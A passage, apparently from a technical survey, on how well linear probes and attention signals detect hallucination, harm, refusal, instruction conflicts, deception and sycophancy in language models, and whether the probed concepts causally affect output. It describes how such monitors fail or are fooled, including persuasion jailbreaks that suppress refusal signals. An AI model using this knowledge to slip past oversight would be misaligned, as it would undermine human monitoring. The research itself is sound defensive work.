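Mason and Anand also measured attention in the last 15 layers, including how concentrated each head's attention was and how similar the attended positions were across layers. They left these measurements out of the verification experiment, partly because the result depends on which layers and heads one combines. In an appendix, they report that a measure of fragmentation in the attention patterns averaged 2.3 for common facts, 8.1 for plausible fabrications and 12.4 for obvious ones. Without the spread of the scores or a detection test,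 these averages don't show how well attention would identify a single false answer.

### Falsehood, familiarity and missing knowledge

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that researchers commonly make three mistakes with probes. The first is to use only two labels, which forces the probe to classify every statement as true or false, even one about a place that doesn't exist. The second is to assume that the model's knowledge matches the researchers' labels, and the third is to look for the signal only at a statement's last token.

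Their alternative, called sAwMIL, has separate probes for true, false and neither. It treats a statement as a bag of tokens, only a few of which carry the signal. The first round of training finds the highest-scoring tokens, and the second trains only on those in the part that settles the statement's truth, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". The method then uses conformal prediction, which sets cut-offs on known examples so that the list of possible labels contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. A reviewer would learn more from a list containing both "true" and "false" than from a score of 0.5, which could mean either an uncertain model or a poor probe.

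Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models on about 22,700 statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Common probes failed to find a reliable direction for truth that transferred between datasets, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model. The signals for true and false were not opposites, and statements that were neither true nor false had a separate signal. But these statements use made-up names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A probe could learn to recognise names absent from the model's training data, which is useful but different from detecting that a claim has no truth value.

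Familiarity matters for real names too. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of wrong answer. A model with no information about an obscure person may guess a birthplace. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may give Chicago as his birthplace, through much the same computation that produces the correct answer that he studied there.

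They separated the two kinds of error by blocking attention from the person's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. On Llama-3-8B, detectors separated guesses from correct answers with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUCs for association-driven errors were only 0.48 to 0.69. So the detectors seem to respond mainly to whether the model is recalling something, and much less to whether what it recalls is true.

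Association-driven errors made up 16% of all errors in this test, but about 29% among the most popular subjects and about 1% among the least popular. A test full of obscure names would therefore overstate how well a probe would work for users who mostly ask about well-known subjects.

### Reading the question instead of the model

A probe can learn to recognise hard questions. To measure how much this matters, Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained classifiers on the question's text and category alone, then counted only the probe's advantage over the best classifier. The probes used the activations at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything.

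The main test had 784 questions, including obscure ones whose answers were probably in the training data and others about events after the models' training ended. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for correct answers was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best question-only classifier, a difference about the size of the noise. Token probability also predicted correctness poorly. It averaged about 0.90 per token in correct answers and 0.86 in the rest, and the two ranges overlapped heavily.

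Predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer was easier. The probe's advantage was 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, which was within the noise. Kazei attributes this to the model having to choose between refusing and answering, so its activations must reflect the choice. The model need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world.

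On two other trivia datasets, however, Llama's correctness probe beat the question-only classifiers by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of Llama's advantage remained after Kazei removed the refusals. Size doesn't seem to explain the gap, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model but gained only 5.8 points on the first dataset. One possible cause is a stage in Llama 3's training that taught it to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. If so, how well a factuality probe works may depend on how the developer trained the model, and an operator would need to retest the probe after each new round of training.

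Test sets can also contain shortcuts that let a detector score well without recognising errors. RAGTruth is a popular collection of model outputs in which people marked text that the supplied source didn't support. It mixes question answering, summarising and writing descriptions from structured data. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of the descriptions contained an error, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that marks every description as wrong and everything else as right. Its AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.70 for Azaria and Mitchell's method and 0.73 for ReDeEP, a detector based on attention and MLP activity. Within single tasks, ReDeEP's AUC was only 0.40 to 0.64.

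A probe can also score well by detecting style instead of factual error. *FlashAttention with Statistics* reports that a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.84 on the unfiltered version of HaluBench, another set of supported and unsupported answers, using only the answers and not the questions or the sources the answers were supposed to match.

### Transfer to new topics and models

Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on RAGTruth, where its overall AUC was 0.80. On answers from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, its AUC fell to 0.51. Kazei moved correctness probes between datasets without retraining them. The Llama 3.2 3B probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label, but the Gemma and Qwen probes did worse than that guess on average.

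Obeso and colleagues found that probes transfer better from long answers to short ones than from short to long. On short trivia answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUC below probes trained on trivia. On long answers, the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long answers. An operator who wants to monitor long answers therefore can't rely on the cheaper labels from short ones.

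Probes transfer better between models. In the same study, when a model processed another model's answers, its probe detected invented details almost as well as in the model's own answers, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* tested models with up to 405 billion parameters and also found that probes worked on text from other models.

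An outside auditor could therefore check a closed model's answers by running an open model over them. But if another model's activations reveal the error almost as well, the signal comes largely from the text and from what the second model has learned about the world. A high factuality score is then weak evidence that the model that wrote the answer represented it as false.

Itkin's detector combines 33 measurements for each word, none of them taken from the original model's internals. They include whether the word appears in the source, whether the source contradicts the sentence, and how unlikely the word is under a small separate model. Scoring each word independently gave an AUC of 0.73 on RAGTruth, while a network that processed the whole sequence of measurements reached 0.84.

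The sequence helps because unsupported words come in runs. The next word was unsupported 90% of the time after an unsupported word, compared with 0.6% of the time after a supported one. Part of the gain depends on later words, which aren't available while the model is writing. A network that read only forward reached 0.80. The AUC was 0.81 on models left out of the training data but only 0.63 on a different dataset. Itkin pooled all three RAGTruth tasks, so differences between the tasks may also have raised the main score.

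### Attention as an input to a detector

Lookback Lens, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, predicts unsupported text from attention alone. As *LEMON* (2026) explains, it compares two averages for each head whenever the model writes a token: the attention per token on the prompt (P) and the attention per token on the answer so far (R). The lookback ratio is

ratio = P / (P + R)

A low ratio means the head attended mostly to the model's own words, which Chuang and colleagues found to be a sign of unsupported text. A logistic regression combines the ratios from all heads into one score.

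Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to a prompt of 200 tokens and 0.4 to an answer of 10 tokens. The average attention per token is 0.003 for the prompt and 0.04 for the answer, so the ratio, which is the prompt average divided by the sum of both averages, is about 0.07. If the answer grows to 100 tokens with the same split, the ratio rises to about 0.43. The ratio therefore depends partly on the answer's length. The prompt also includes the opening token, so an attention sink there can give a head a high ratio even if the head takes no information from the instructions.

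Later detectors use attention differently. *AggTruth* (2025) criticizes Lookback Lens for including the system prompt and the question, and combines only the attention on the supplied passages. *HalluZig* (2026) tracks how the pattern of attention changes through the model, and *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) uses how widely attention is spread. These detectors can use far more information than would be preserved in an audit record of five positions and their average weights.

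Itkin compared attention with text-based measurements on the RAGTruth answers written by open models. Lookback ratios, which are computed from attention, had an AUC of 0.73 with the original logistic regression and 0.84 with the sequence network. The text-based measurements reached 0.82 with the same network, and combining the two gave 0.87. Attention therefore added some information that the text-based measurements lacked.

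The attention weights in this comparison came from running Qwen3-14B on finished answers that Llama 2 and Mistral models had generated, so the weights can't have caused the errors in those answers, though they predicted them well.

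## Accuracy tests of probes for harm, refusal and conflicting instructions

A policy tension flag is meant to mark a request that conflicts with the model's rules, so the probe behind it has to respond to the request and the rule together. For example, a request for a refund after six weeks should score high under a 30-day return policy and low under a 60-day one. Most published probes detect something narrower, such as a harmful topic or a coming refusal, and the most direct test for a response to the combination found little evidence of one.

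### Whether a compliance detector uses the rule

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) tested detectors that are supposed to check text against written rules. The paper's own difference-of-means probe scored cases from 20 areas of regulation and company policy, and each case paired a rule with a scenario. The probe's average AUC on Llama-3.2-1B was 0.952. Refitting it without the rules gave an AUC of 0.955, as did refitting it with rules from unrelated areas. The AUC was only 0.563 with the rule but no scenario, so the probe had learned to recognise scenarios that sound like violations.

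A company that keeps personal data for 400 days sounds guilty under almost any rule, so these cases can be solved without reading the rule. Sadhu and colleagues therefore built a test in which neither part gives away the answer. Each set crosses two rules with two scenarios, as in this invented example:

| Rule | Data deleted after 30 days | Data deleted after 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete within 90 days | Complies | Violates |
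| Keep for at least 90 days | Violates | Complies |

Across 200 such sets, a classifier based on word frequencies had an AUC of exactly 0.5. The other detectors included guard models, which are separate models that screen text.

| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original probe, on three models | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Best probe trained on the crossed sets | 0.670 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which don't receive the rule | 0.50 to 0.52 |
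| Latent Policy Guard, which receives the rule | 0.535 |
| Language model answering with one token | 0.507 |
| The same language model reasoning step by step | 0.849 |

The score of 0.670 came from a small neural network trained on Qwen3-8B's activations. The relation between rule and scenario can therefore be partly decoded in that model, but too weakly to help a reviewer much. The step-by-step result covers only 40 of the 200 sets and took far more computation per case. The gap may exist because a probe can detect a comparison only if the model has already made it, and writing out the reasoning gives the model more steps in which to make it.

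Latent Policy Guard also cites a clause as relevant, and the citation was correct 91% to 95% of the time. But when Sadhu and colleagues replaced that clause with one that permitted the behaviour, the verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases. A correct citation in an audit record would therefore not show that the verdict depended on the cited clause.

No probe can detect a violation that depends on a fact the model never receives. In one case from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the user asks for a staffing document that only managers and the personnel department may see, but nothing the agent can see mentions the restriction. Each model tested broke the hidden policy in 54 to 59 of 60 such cases.

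### Probes for conflicting instructions

A narrower flag could mark a disagreement between two instructions in the prompt. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) counts two instructions as conflicting if one violates the other's constraints. To handle a conflict correctly, a model has to identify the instructions, work out which one takes priority, and write a response that follows it. Developers could label examples by any of these stages and get different probes. *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (2026) counts a case as positive only if the instructions conflict and the response breaks the system's constraints. The refund answer would be positive here. If the assistant had refused the refund, the conflict would still exist but the case would be negative.

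The most detailed accuracy test concerns which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. For *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON (a data format) and to answer in plain prose. They put one instruction from each pair in the system prompt, where an operator's instructions go, and the other in the user's message. The eight models tested followed the system prompt in 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 96% of these conflicts.

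Probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last prompt token predicted with up to 97% accuracy which of two conflicting instructions the answer would follow. A better baseline than guessing, which would give 50%, is a classifier given only the pair of instructions, the style of their wording and which one was in the system prompt. It reached 80%, because the model usually follows some instructions over others whatever its internal state. A difference-of-means probe did almost no better, at 81%. The best probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b reached 95% and 93%, 20 and 16 points above the same kind of classifier.

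These probes can therefore predict which of two conflicting instructions the model will follow before it writes anything, but they do not detect whether a prompt contains a conflict. Every training example contained one, so the probes would still score an ordinary prompt for one side or the other. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B that predicted the outcome with AUCs above 0.89, but they have the same limitation. Zeng also found that conflicts between system and user had a different direction from conflicts between, say, a CEO and an intern, so a probe trained on one kind might fail on the other.

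Zeng also measured how much each instruction's tokens raised or lowered the score of the first output token through attention. When system and user instructions conflicted, they pushed the score in opposite directions in only about 26% of prompts. A contradiction that is obvious in the text may therefore not show up as opposing influences on the first output token. Both studies used instructions about matters such as language, length and format, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to safety rules.

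Probes for conflicts between a supplied text and the model's stored knowledge are trained on examples both with and without a conflict. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) trained such probes on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and they worked best in the middle layers. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) found that the conflict signal in Llama-2-7B peaked around layers 13 and 14 on three datasets and faded in later layers.

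*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) contains the closest published equivalent of a per-token conflict flag. Its probes label each token a vision-language model generates as having either no conflict or one of several types of conflict among the image, the text and stored knowledge. In the refund conversation, a probe of this type might flag a 30-day limit that differs from the return periods common in the training data, even if the customer's request were within the rules.

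### Harmful requests and refusals

Researchers often train safety probes on harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. These examples can't show whether the probe has learned to detect harm or refusal, because the two always occur together. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where Llama and Qwen chat models refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones.

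At the last token of the user's instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model would answer were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they were closer to activations for harmless requests that the model would also answer. Harmless requests that the model would refuse showed the opposite pattern. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

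| Case | Harm score at the end of the instruction | Refusal score at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request answered | High | Low |
| Harmless request refused | Low | High |

If someone hides a request for bomb-making instructions in a persuasive story and the model answers it, a record containing only a refusal flag would look normal. A harm probe is more likely to detect the problem, because some of these attacks suppress the refusal signal much more than the harm signal. On Qwen2, a detector that Zhao and colleagues built from the harm signal correctly classified 75% of persuasion attacks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

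Suppose a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, and the model refuses. A high refusal score with a low harm score would suggest that the model was overcautious. If the record had only a single policy tension flag, the reviewer either couldn't tell this case from the bomb request or would see only one of the two, depending on the token position.

The harm and refusal scores both need careful labels. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary between categories of risk, so one harm probe may not cover them all. In a discussion of the work, they also accepted that the refusal direction may reflect producing words such as "No" or "Sorry" more than deciding to decline. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation between harm and refusal and describes a training method that links them. An operator who used this method would have to check whether the two flags still differed.

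### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, by Bajwa and Poesio, shows how far a safety probe's accuracy can fall on unfamiliar text. They trained five probes for each of three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. Four apply either logistic regression or difference-of-means to either the last token or the average over all tokens. The fifth is a logistic regression that learns how much weight to give each token.

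The high-stakes examples contrast situations such as planning a park with situations such as assessing a dam that might fail. In the sycophancy examples, a professor states a belief and the assistant agrees with it or corrects it. In 29% of the negative examples, the assistant agrees because the professor is right, so the probe couldn't detect sycophancy from agreement alone. The table shows the best result among the five probes in each column. The new data consists of role-played lies, real conversations with an assistant, and false claims about arithmetic.

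| Behaviour | AUC, similar data | AUC, new data | Hit rate at 1% false alarms, similar data | Hit rate at 1% false alarms, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.706 | Too few examples | 8% |
| High stakes | 0.996 | 0.774 | 94% | 7% |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 | 87% | 20% |

Hit rates matter more than AUCs for a record that has to keep false alarms low. Despite its AUC of 0.774, one probe catches only about 5% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes ones. The 7% hit rate in the table comes from a different probe, with an AUC of 0.755.

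On another deception test, the best AUC was 0.992. Each answer appears twice in the test's 54 examples, and only the system prompt determines whether it is honest or deceptive. The training data has the same design, so the probe may have learned to recognise deceptive settings more than lies. Model size could also explain part of the drop on role-played lies, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues earlier reached 0.964 on them with a probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

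Bajwa and Poesio's interface colours each token by its probe score. In one example, a user asks whether quitting a job is a good idea, and the highest scores fall on the assistant's words "Yes, of course". A reviewer would see something similar in a per-token record. But the accuracy tests scored whole examples, so they don't measure how often a single token's colour is right.

They also added the probes' directions to the activations in five neighbouring layers. They then asked the steered model whether a transcript showed the behaviour, and had another model rate the steered model's own text from 1 to 10. On real conversations, steering towards high stakes shifted the model's answers about transcripts by 1.34 times the normal gap between low- and high-stakes conversations, but the rating of its own text rose only from 1.7 to 2.4.

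At one setting for sycophancy about arithmetic, the rating of the generated text rose from 1.0 to 9.4, but the model became less likely to describe a transcript as sycophantic. The text also lost much of its coherence. A direction can therefore have different effects on how the model judges a conversation and on what it writes. Each rating is an average over only 24 outputs, and Bajwa and Poesio did not check the rating model against human ratings.

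### Whether a probe gives consistent answers under negation

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe without labels. It adds "Yes" and "No" to each statement and gives the two versions scores of p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

This pushes one score towards 1 and the other towards 0. Because the training doesn't specify the intended concept, the probe may learn an unrelated feature.

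Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, check for this with pairs of harmful and safe statements. In some pairs the only difference is the word "not", as in a claim that a group of people is inferior and its negation. A consistent probe that accepts one statement should reject the other. Their Contradiction Index measures how far it fails to do so:

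CI = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

If the probe gives the safe statement a "Yes" score of 0.92 and a "No" score of 0.08, and gives the harmful one 0.11 and 0.89, the index is 0.17. If it accepts both statements, with "Yes" scores of 0.85 and 0.88 and "No" scores of 0.15 and 0.12, the index is 0.77. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has an index of 0.5.

A second measure, Polar Consistency, compares accepting one statement with rejecting the other:

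PC = ½[(p(safe, Yes) − p(harmful, No))² + (p(safe, No) − p(harmful, Yes))²] · s

Here s is 1 if the "Yes" and "No" versions favour the same statement, and −1 if they favour different ones. The consistent probe above gets about 0.001. Sadiekh and colleagues also give an example with "Yes" scores of 0.74 and 0.84 and "No" scores of 0.26 and 0.46, which gets −0.21. Neither measure shows whether a probe is right, because a probe that always favours the harmful statement can be just as consistent.

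Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models. In those with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with only 1.6% in the smaller models. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.27 and the Contradiction Index by 0.32 on average. Replacing the negated pairs with reworded ones changed these measures by only 0.03 and 0.07. The probe was therefore responding to the meaning of "not" rather than just to an extra word, although this comparison leaves out cases where the probe separated the statements poorly.

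An operator could run the same check on a policy probe. If the probe flags both "this order qualifies for a refund" and "this order does not qualify for a refund", it is probably detecting the topic of refunds. The inconsistency could come from the probe or from the model's activations, so it doesn't prove that the model holds contradictory beliefs.

### Separating a concept from its vocabulary

XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that uses the same alarming words in harmful and harmless requests, such as killing a person and killing a Python process. This makes it harder for a probe to rely on vocabulary. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest with four base models (models without chat training). The probes' AUCs were 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a text-only classifier's.

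The advantage was less reliable on 2,474 prompts from other sources, where it ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Matched pairs in the training data had reduced the probes' dependence on vocabulary but had not removed it. The probes still worked after developers turned the base models into chat and reasoning models. Their AUC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°.

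*False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and on how instructions were phrased. When the test texts controlled for these patterns, accuracy in one comparison fell from 100% to 27.5% on the AdvBench dataset and from 99.3% to 18.0% on JailbreakBench. Both of the lower figures are far below 50%, so the patterns were leading the probe to the wrong answer.

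A compliance probe can also score well by detecting tone instead of compliance. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a direction that separates positive from negative film reviews and applied it to their regulatory cases. Its average AUC was 0.914, compared with 0.952 for the compliance probe. They had decided in advance that the compliance probe should clearly beat the best simple method in at least 12 of the 20 areas, but it did so in 11.

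Probe scores for individual tokens can be more misleading than scores for whole prompts. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) listed the words that scored highest for various kinds of harm. Many were clearly related to the harm, but others were ordinary words such as "say", "top" and "stopped". A reviewer who saw "top" flagged could easily invent a reason for it.

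Translating the test prompts would be a stricter control because it changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. A probe trained on English that still worked in Finnish could not be relying on English trigger words. A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, since the model itself might be worse at Finnish.

### Labels to use in place of "policy tension"

A record could replace the policy tension flag with narrower labels, each limited to what tests of that kind of probe support.

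| Label | Evidence the operator would need | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles a harmful request | Tests on harmless requests with the same vocabulary | May flag harmless requests that sound alarming |
| Refusal likely | Comparison with the model's actual responses | Stays low if an attack gets the model to comply |
| Likely to follow the user over the system prompt | A separate check that the two conflict | Tested mainly on format, language and style |
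| Supplied text conflicts with learned knowledge | Examples with and without such a conflict | Does not concern rules |
| Resembles a rule violation | Tests on the same area of regulation | Takes no account of which rule applies |

None of these labels would show that the assistant broke the shop's 30-day rule. That would require checking the answer against the rule, for example with a model that reasons through the case step by step, and the record would have to store the rule's wording and version with the result. Probe scores could help decide which answers to check, a use that Sadhu and colleagues support. For the refund answer, ordinary software could compare the 30-day limit with the 42 days since purchase, or with the time since delivery if the shop has that date.

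## Experiments on whether the model uses a probed concept

Even when a flag's label is accurate, only an intervention can show whether the concept affected the text. Before intervening, researchers need to know that the probe detects something in the model's activations and hasn't just learned the labels on its own.

### How much a probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. They trained one probe to predict parts of speech and an identical probe to predict arbitrary labels. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, which it kept everywhere it appeared, so "refund" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary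 ones. The table shows results for ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same network learned randomly assigned labels almost as well. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

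Newer control tasks use arbitrary labels that follow a shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early positions, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. One control therefore gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

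An operator could test the factuality concern flag by giving each number a random label and training the probe on those labels. If the probe learned to flag an arbitrary half of all numbers as easily as it learned to flag wrong ones, its score for "60" would mean little. If the random labels were harder to learn, that would show that the probe depends on information in the activations, but not that the model uses that information.

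### Removing the concept

In *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), the test is to delete a concept from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (w · h)w

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the dot product is 2, so h′ = h − 2w = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ with w is 0. Every other activation also has a dot product of 0 with w after this step, so the probe gives them all the same score.

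A new probe may still find the concept in another direction after the first is removed. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a linear probe did almost no better than always guessing the most common label. Some later studies have removed only one direction. According to the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026), this "is not a necessity test".

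Removing any direction from an activation can make a model's predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. They tested BERT, which predicted words with 94% accuracy before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76% | 7% | 12% |
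| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity | 133 | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83% | 94% | 94% |

BERT clearly used parts of speech. It didn't seem to use phrase boundaries at this stage, although probes identified them far more accurately than guessing, which would be right 59% of the time. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing random directions was almost as harmful.

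Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels again and retrained the last part of the model to check whether they had also deleted correlated information. Word accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had removed more than intended.

In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase endings lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. The model may therefore use a concept slightly in one task and not at all in another.

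Later work found the same mismatch in models that generate text. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied tiny two-layer models that process nested brackets. Probes could extract the nesting depth, but removing it had almost no effect.

*Decodability is Not Causality* tested a true/false probe whose features overlapped little with those the model used. Removing the features aligned only with the probe moved the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared features, but changed far fewer answers, so a probe's score can be a poor guide to how a removal affects the model's answers. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changed answers weren't a sign of a breakdown. But in one test, 86 of 90 changes went from "True" to "False" regardless of which was correct, so removing the shared features controlled the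 answer without making the model more truthful.

### Steering and the comparisons it needs

Steering adds to an activation h instead of deleting from it. The experimenter chooses a direction v of length 1 and a strength α, then replaces h with h + αv at one or more layers. The remaining layers run as usual, and the experimenter compares the output with that of an unchanged run.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, show why this comparison isn't enough by itself. Gemma 2 2B normally put code-formatting marks around its JSON output, and the team found a direction that stopped it. Any sufficiently large change might disrupt formatting, so they also tried 100 random directions of the same size, none of which removed the marks. When they varied the strength, the marks always appeared below 2.5 and never above 3.5, so a single trial at a strength of 2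 would have suggested that the direction had no effect. They also checked the model's answers to the arithmetic questions, which were still always correct.

The same model gave a very different result for invented places and people. A probe could tell questions about them from questions about real ones with an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. Strengthening this signal by adding the difference-of-means direction made the model invent more answers. Galeone and colleagues also cite Arditi and colleagues, who found that changing a refusal direction changes how often a model refuses.

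Steering a model with a factuality direction can change how it answers questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) took a direction associated with correct answers and tested it on 617 questions that hadn't been used to find it. In Qwen2-7B, going from the most negative to the most positive steering strength changed the result by 9.1 percentage points, and only the learned direction had a statistically significant effect. In all six models tested, its effect was at least 4 points larger than that of the control directions.

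A failed steering attempt is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept, because later layers can undo the change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at one layer with a probe's weights disappeared within a few layers, but steering across a range of layers had an effect that lasted until the output.

Successful steering shows that a direction can influence the output. If adding the factuality direction lowered the probability of "60", we would know that a larger value along it would have made "60" less likely, but the value in the recorded run might have been too small to matter, or something else might have determined the token. The added vector could also have worked by a route that is inactive in normal runs, as in the network that Makelov and colleagues described. One direction can also have several effects. For example, a sycophancy direction made Llama-3.1-8B's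 own writing more sycophantic but its judgements of transcripts less so.

### Whether probe accuracy predicts causal effect

The correlations so far suggest that accurate probes do not usually find concepts that models use, and that a reviewer therefore cannot treat accuracy as even a rough substitute for an intervention. In the table, a correlation of 0 means that two rankings are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical.

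| What the study compared | Across | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy and the harm from removing the concept (Elazar and colleagues) | 6 linguistic properties | About 0.09 |
| A feature's alignment with a truth probe and its estimated effect on the answer (*Decodability is Not Causality*) | Features of one layer | 0.10 |
| Accuracy of the model's own output step, applied early, and the effect of steering (Billa) | 24 concepts, in five models | 0.86 to 0.91 |

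Elazar and colleagues print their correlation as 8.5, apparently a percentage. With only six properties, it can't rule out a moderate relationship.

The much higher figures come from Billa (2026), *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, which used the logit lens instead of a trained probe. This method applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, and Billa checked whether the correct next word already ranked first. Steering worked well for concepts that the lens could detect. Part of the correlation comes from concepts that the lens never detected and that steering couldn't affect. Without those concepts, the correlation was about 0.5 on two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 on three others.

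A trained probe's accuracy did not help identify which layers to steer. On Gemma-2-2B, the probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering the early layers had no effect. Steering at layer 22 changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France", while the same change at layer 13 had no effect. Billa's method applies to concepts that the model expresses as a single next word, so it can't directly assess a concept such as factuality concern.

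*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that the mismatch between decoding and causal effect also varies between models. Two Llama models had fairly high decoding and causal scores, but Qwen3 14B often had reasonable decoding scores and little causal effect.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation based on 50 concepts and four models. For a small step v, they write the change in the probability of a concept's words as a product:

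change ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

Here Jv is the resulting change in each token's output score, and r is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. Each token is weighted by its probability in both the standard deviation σ and the correlation. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the step affects the output. The second, responsiveness, is highest when the concept's words are neither very unlikely nor almost certain. The third, alignment, measures whether the step favours those words over others.

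In the refund example, the probability of "60" is more responsive to a change in its output score than the probability of an unlikely token would be. Adding 1 to the score would raise the probability of "60" from 0.46 to about 0.70, but would raise a token's probability from 0.01 to only about 0.03.

The effect of steering fell by 84% when capacity was low and by 95% when responsiveness was low. Poor alignment could make steering suppress the concept. The best direction for promoting a concept also differed greatly between texts, with a cosine below 0.2 in most models. A probe has one fixed direction, so it may be close to the causal direction in some answers and far from it in others.

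Shafran and Geva also trained probes that could use only the directions to which the output was most sensitive. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. An operator might accept lower accuracy in exchange for flags that are more likely to reflect something later layers respond to.

### Concepts that Claude could report and use

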